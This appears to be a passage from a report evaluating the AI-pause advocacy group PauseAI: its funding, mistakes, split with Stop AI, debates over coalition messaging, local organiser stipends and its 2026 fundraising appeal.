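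The total also excludes PauseAI US, which raises its own money. In November 2024, PauseAI US had funding only until the end of the year, after a grant programme that had previously supported it gave it nothing in the main round. Its salaries cost about $260,000 a year, more than PauseAI's average annual budget. PauseAI US later received a $200,000 grant, according to the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026).

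In mid-2026, PauseAI itself had enough money to last until October. Fournes and da Rui estimated that it needed $300,000 a year just to keep its executive team and continue operating.

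## Mistakes, criticism and the lessons for the next phase

The best-documented mistake of PauseAI's first year was in the press release for the protest outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024. Elmore, who wrote the release weeks in advance, confused two of OpenAI's documents, partly because she was doing the work of a press office alone.

### The error about OpenAI and the military

Elmore began planning a general protest against OpenAI about six weeks before the event. News then broke that the company had revised its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its products, and had taken a contract with the Pentagon. She made reversing the revision the protest's "small ask", a topical demand meant to interest reporters, while the "big ask" remained a pause.

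Elmore's press release said "charter" where she meant OpenAI's usage policy. The charter contains the company's guiding principles, so a reader would have thought OpenAI had broken a basic commitment, when it had changed its rules for customers. The error also appeared in other publicity, and Elmore repeated it aloud several times. She says hearing herself say it half convinced her it was true. Volunteers had proofread the text but missed the mistake because the sentence made sense.

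When Elmore discovered the mistake, she spent hours looking for every place it had appeared. She corrected the wording, added a note that an earlier version had been wrong, and told the protesters' group chat. She could not reach people who had only seen a flyer or a public listing. The protest went ahead with the same demands.

Mikhail Samin, who took part, thought Elmore should have done more. That night he sent her a draft article for comment. By her account, it accused her of something like a bait and switch and called for "mechanisms" in the effective altruism community to prevent unilateral action of this kind. Elmore suggested changes and told him he could publish it. The next day she posted her own explanation, in which she denied misleading anyone on purpose and said that PauseAI US did not need or want the community's approval.

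Elmore's explanation is believable, since she corrected the error before the protest and left a visible note. Cancelling the protest would have been excessive, because OpenAI had changed its policy and the demand to reverse the change made sense under either description. But some people may have protested believing that OpenAI had broken its charter. Elmore could have corrected this at the protest, and her account does not mention that she did.

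She decided that her first employee would check all publicity, because volunteers who did not know the details could not catch substantive errors.

### The split over breaking the law

In a later forum comment about Stop AI, Elmore said she had "kicked the founders out of PauseAI" because they wanted to do illegal things and disruptive stunts. Stop AI, formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, wants a ban on developing artificial general intelligence. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Elmore's comment gives only her side and no date, but the split probably took place during PauseAI's first year or soon after.

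Elmore was replying to someone who had blamed PauseAI for interrupting a talk by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and calling him a murderer. The person checked with a friend, learned that Stop AI had done it, and apologised. She complained that Stop AI had practically stolen PauseAI's name.

Other critics may also have confused the two groups. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, Eevee (2024) asked EA Forum users for their objections. Matrice Jacobine answered that blockading an AI company's office would only make campaigners look like a caricature of doomsayers. Blockades are Stop AI's tactic, and PauseAI had expelled people for wanting to use such tactics, so PauseAI was apparently taking some of the blame for Stop AI's conduct.

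Marcus Abramovitch objected to PauseAI's legal protests too. He called them juvenile and said protesters had called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic evil. When others asked for evidence, he found a video in which protesters chanted that the companies "suck" and that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were reckless. He conceded that he might have misremembered, but thought the chants would still put off people who knew little about the subject. Ben West considered "reckless" a mild word for a protest.

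Events at Stop AI in late 2025 made the separation look wise, because PauseAI would have had to answer for them if Stop AI's founders had stayed. One of the group's leaders said that co-founder Sam Kirchner had punched him in a dispute about the organisation. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who disappeared days later. The group feared he might attack OpenAI, so it warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

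PauseAI has been less strict about protests that are drastic but peaceful. When three men went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2025, PauseAI said in its newsletter that it had not organised the strikes but greatly respected the strikers. It hoped the attention would push the companies' leaders to explain themselves. By 2026 it had made nonviolence a fixed rule, and Fournes and da Rui promised that it would publicly break with anyone who advocated violence in its name.

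### Extinction risk or every complaint about AI

PauseAI's organisers have found it hard to decide whether to join forces with people who oppose AI for other reasons. In its November 2024 roadmap, PauseAI planned alliances with artists, worried parents, climate activists and trade unions.

One organiser who tried recruiting people through concerns other than extinction risk changed their mind about the approach. In an online comment, probably from mid-2025, they said they had spent about a year at PauseAI Global thinking about the question. They had once expected these recruits to become concerned about extinction risk later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case. PauseAI persuaded the organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share its material, but got no response. Campaigns about copyright also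 attracted little attention.

The organiser concluded that extinction should come first in everything PauseAI does. At a protest over Google DeepMind's broken safety commitments, the placards, speeches and a comic sketch all presented extinction as a main reason to care about the broken promises.

A Facebook group and a few campaigns are not much evidence, and the artists may have ignored people they didn't know. Illustrators did come to the London march that PauseAI organised with Pull the Plug in February 2026.

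One first-time protester at that march, who feared extinction from AI but otherwise welcomed progress in it, disliked most of the speeches. Speakers attacked monopolies and complained that nuclear reactors would power data centres, and the event felt to them like a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies. A chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement led to a long argument in PauseAI UK's chat group, and the people who objected to the word "techbros" seem to have won.

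Another forum user recalled an off-topic speech at an earlier protest, outside OpenAI in March 2024. The speaker, whom the user considered by far the best there, condemned the violence AI companies were doing to Palestine. The user may have meant the February protest, which had a military theme.

The first-time protester mostly blamed the partner groups. A second participant, commenting on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, complained that a PauseAI representative's speech at the march had not mentioned extinction. This criticism is more serious because PauseAI can choose what its own speakers say.

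The same participant disputed Fournes and da Rui's claim that people worried about present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly after the march, and the claim does look wrong. The organising groups had agreed on that demand beforehand, and people at the assembly sat at tables and listed their concerns. The first-time protester also remembered a long list, with extinction at the top. One table had agreed only that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

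A full-time volunteer defended the march by saying it was aimed at journalists and the public, most of whom had hardly thought about superintelligence. Two Transformer articles from outside the movement support a broad approach. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* attributes part of the climate movement's success to linking immediate harms, such as traffic pollution, with long-term risk. *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, can rally only so many people.

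Jacobine thought a coalition would fight the wrong systems. Hardly anyone believes that image generators threaten human survival, and restricting them could harm small research groups while large companies bought licences. Another user, Jason, questioned whether campaigners had a better option. If people worried about extinction are too weak to influence a coalition, they are probably also too weak to defeat the AI industry alone.

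A commenter on the 2026 appeal passed on a related warning from a private group chat. The worry was that inexperienced campaigners might build up public anger that skilled politicians or companies then use for their own ends. AI companies could, for example, set up a sham safety consortium, get it a say over which research is allowed, and have everyone else's work banned. A PauseAI staff member agreed that the danger was real but said that a precise demand and well-trained local leaders would make the movement harder to capture. That answer supports strict control over the message, which is difficult at a joint march.

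Campaigning only on extinction also has a drawback, because PauseAI must then persuade people that a pause would reduce the risk substantially. An artist who wants to protect their income can support a pause whether or not they believe that. In the discussion that Eevee started, Matthew Barnett wrote that he expected AI to bring enormous benefits. He would not accept a five-year delay that cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, but might campaign for one that cut it by ten. Søren Elverlin replied that he expected a reduction of about ten points.

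PauseAI has not chosen between focusing on catastrophic risk and appealing to other concerns about AI. Fournes and da Rui say they want a movement focused squarely on that risk, yet in 2026 PauseAI ran a campaign that used fear of unemployment to introduce people to the subject. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of its recruits cared much less about extinction than about other grievances, but said the group still kept its message to politicians on extinction.

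The allies later marched separately in London. PauseAI UK marched on 21 November 2026 to demand a pause, while Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to a march on 5 December about surveillance, data centres, copyright and other present harms.

### Paying local organisers

PauseAI's main plan after its first year was to spend money on local groups. In August 2024, it proposed to donors that local organisers each receive €2,100 a year for eight hours of work a week, or about €5 an hour. This was the most that Dutch tax law lets a volunteer receive tax-free. Each organiser would have to hold at least six events a year, three of them for activities such as protesting, leafleting or writing letters. Twenty organisers would cost €42,000, or €350 per event if each held the minimum.

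PauseAI raised about twice its target, but almost all of the money came from one person. Manifund's ledger lists sixteen donations totalling $93,574, of which $85,500 came from Greg Colbourn. He had given $90,000 before fees, and gave the same amount to PauseAI US. The other fifteen donations came to about $8,000, which was less than a fifth of the target and enough to pay three or four organisers. Colbourn thought that only a global moratorium could save humanity, and urged other wealthy people to give similar amounts.

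Two of the three risks Meindertsma named in the appeal are hard to reduce together, because tighter control might keep local organisers from misrepresenting the dangers of AI but might also discourage them.

Lucie Philippon, commenting on the appeal, thought misrepresentation was already happening. She admired PauseAI's work overall but called some of PauseAI France's messages "very click-baity and somewhat misleading", without giving examples. In 2026, a commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, praised PauseAI France for sound analysis and for publicly challenging prominent sceptics. The group may have improved, or the two commenters may have had different material in mind.

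The stipends continued on a smaller scale. In December 2025, PauseAI asked for €21,000 to support at least ten volunteers through 2026 at the same €175 a month. It did not report in that request how many of the original twenty places it had filled or how many events those organisers had held, so donors could not judge whether the first round had worked.

### What became of the roadmap

The roadmap of November 2024 set out what PauseAI would do with different amounts of new money. The sums are probably in euros.

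| Plan | New money required | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Organising director | None | In post by September 2025 |
| Alliances with other causes | None | Joint march in London, February 2026 |
| Social media director | 100,000–200,000 | Not among the posts advertised in September 2025 |
| Press director | 200,000–500,000 | A communications director by mid-2026 |
| Policy director | 500,000–1 million | Advertised in September 2025, still wanted in June 2026 |
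| Money for local chapters | 500,000–1 million | Stipends, and staff costs in Britain until mid-2026 |

PauseAI also planned its biggest protest yet for the February 2025 AI summit in France. Turnout in Britain fell that month.

PauseAI's online roadmap does not reliably show its progress. The June 2026 version still listed a plan to hire an organising director, though PauseAI had filled the post months earlier. That version no longer included the online summit, the marketing director or the software engineer, and it added a web designer and a campaign director.

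The Future of Life Institute's grant allowed PauseAI to advertise four paid jobs in September 2025: a policy director, a community manager and leaders for the British and French groups. Fournes took over as chief executive that December. Until then, about twenty people had shared the leadership. Different members attended each meeting, and they made decisions on a sprawling chat server. Fournes replaced this with a small paid team and a rule that anything not written down does not count.

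Fournes and da Rui admit some failures in the earlier years. The first team retreat produced nothing clear, and some local groups ended because one or two volunteers got busy or moved away. PauseAI now wants experienced organisers to train new ones, so that a group can survive losing its leader.

PauseAI also became a federation. Its national groups, more than fifteen by mid-2026, run their own work but must accept a charter, a code of conduct and shared guidance on messages. PauseAI Global can withdraw a group's right to use the name. This is a reasonable answer to the conflict between control and initiative in the 2024 appeal, although nobody yet knows whether PauseAI Global would expel a large national group over its message.

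The federation also made national groups responsible for raising their own money. Miller put the British group's costs at about £100,000 a year. PauseAI Global had paid all of this but could continue only until the end of June 2026. PauseAI UK then appealed to donors when it had about three months of money left. PauseAI France already had staff on its own payroll, so the model can work, but the British group had to become independent when the central organisation was short of money.

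### The appeal of 2026

PauseAI Global appealed for money in June 2026, when it had enough to last until October. A reader asked what volunteers should expect, and PauseAI replied in the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that it had just heard of a donation that should fund it for another two months. It said it would go back to relying on volunteers if its money nearly ran out. A PauseAI Australia volunteer added that the Australian group would continue regardless.

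That donation would have funded PauseAI Global until about December. The British group survived October, since Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* names it as the organiser of the November march. But by then it was supposed to be raising its own funds, so its survival does not show whether PauseAI Global still has paid staff.

Some readers objected that the appeal gave PauseAI US only one sentence, which described it as a distinct entity with different leaders and a different approach. A commenter, davekasten, argued that nobody could evaluate one organisation without the other, because they share a name and had been closely linked at the start. He accused Elmore of making personal attacks online on him and others who work on AI safety, and said that both organisations had refused his requests to oppose the attacks.

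In reply, Alvaro Cuba, PauseAI US's development director, defended Elmore's posts as a serious moral challenge to people who join AI companies, and a colleague said the organisation's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional offices. Another reader who looked through the posts found much of their content appealing. A PauseAI Global staff member said the shared history was not central to the appeal and promised a fuller answer, but then left it to Fournes, who was on leave.

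A would-be donor raised the related problem that companies are developing frontier AI mainly in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, and PauseAI Global works in neither. This person guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it began with American rather than Australian policymakers, but admitted having no evidence for the figure. Australian volunteers replied that countries outside the US-China rivalry could propose a treaty without seeming to surrender.

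Keeping the two organisations separate makes sense legally, and PauseAI Global is not responsible for what Elmore posts. But it lists the February 2024 protest at OpenAI, which she ran, among its own milestones. If it wants credit for her work in the first year, donors can fairly expect it to explain how the two organisations were connected.
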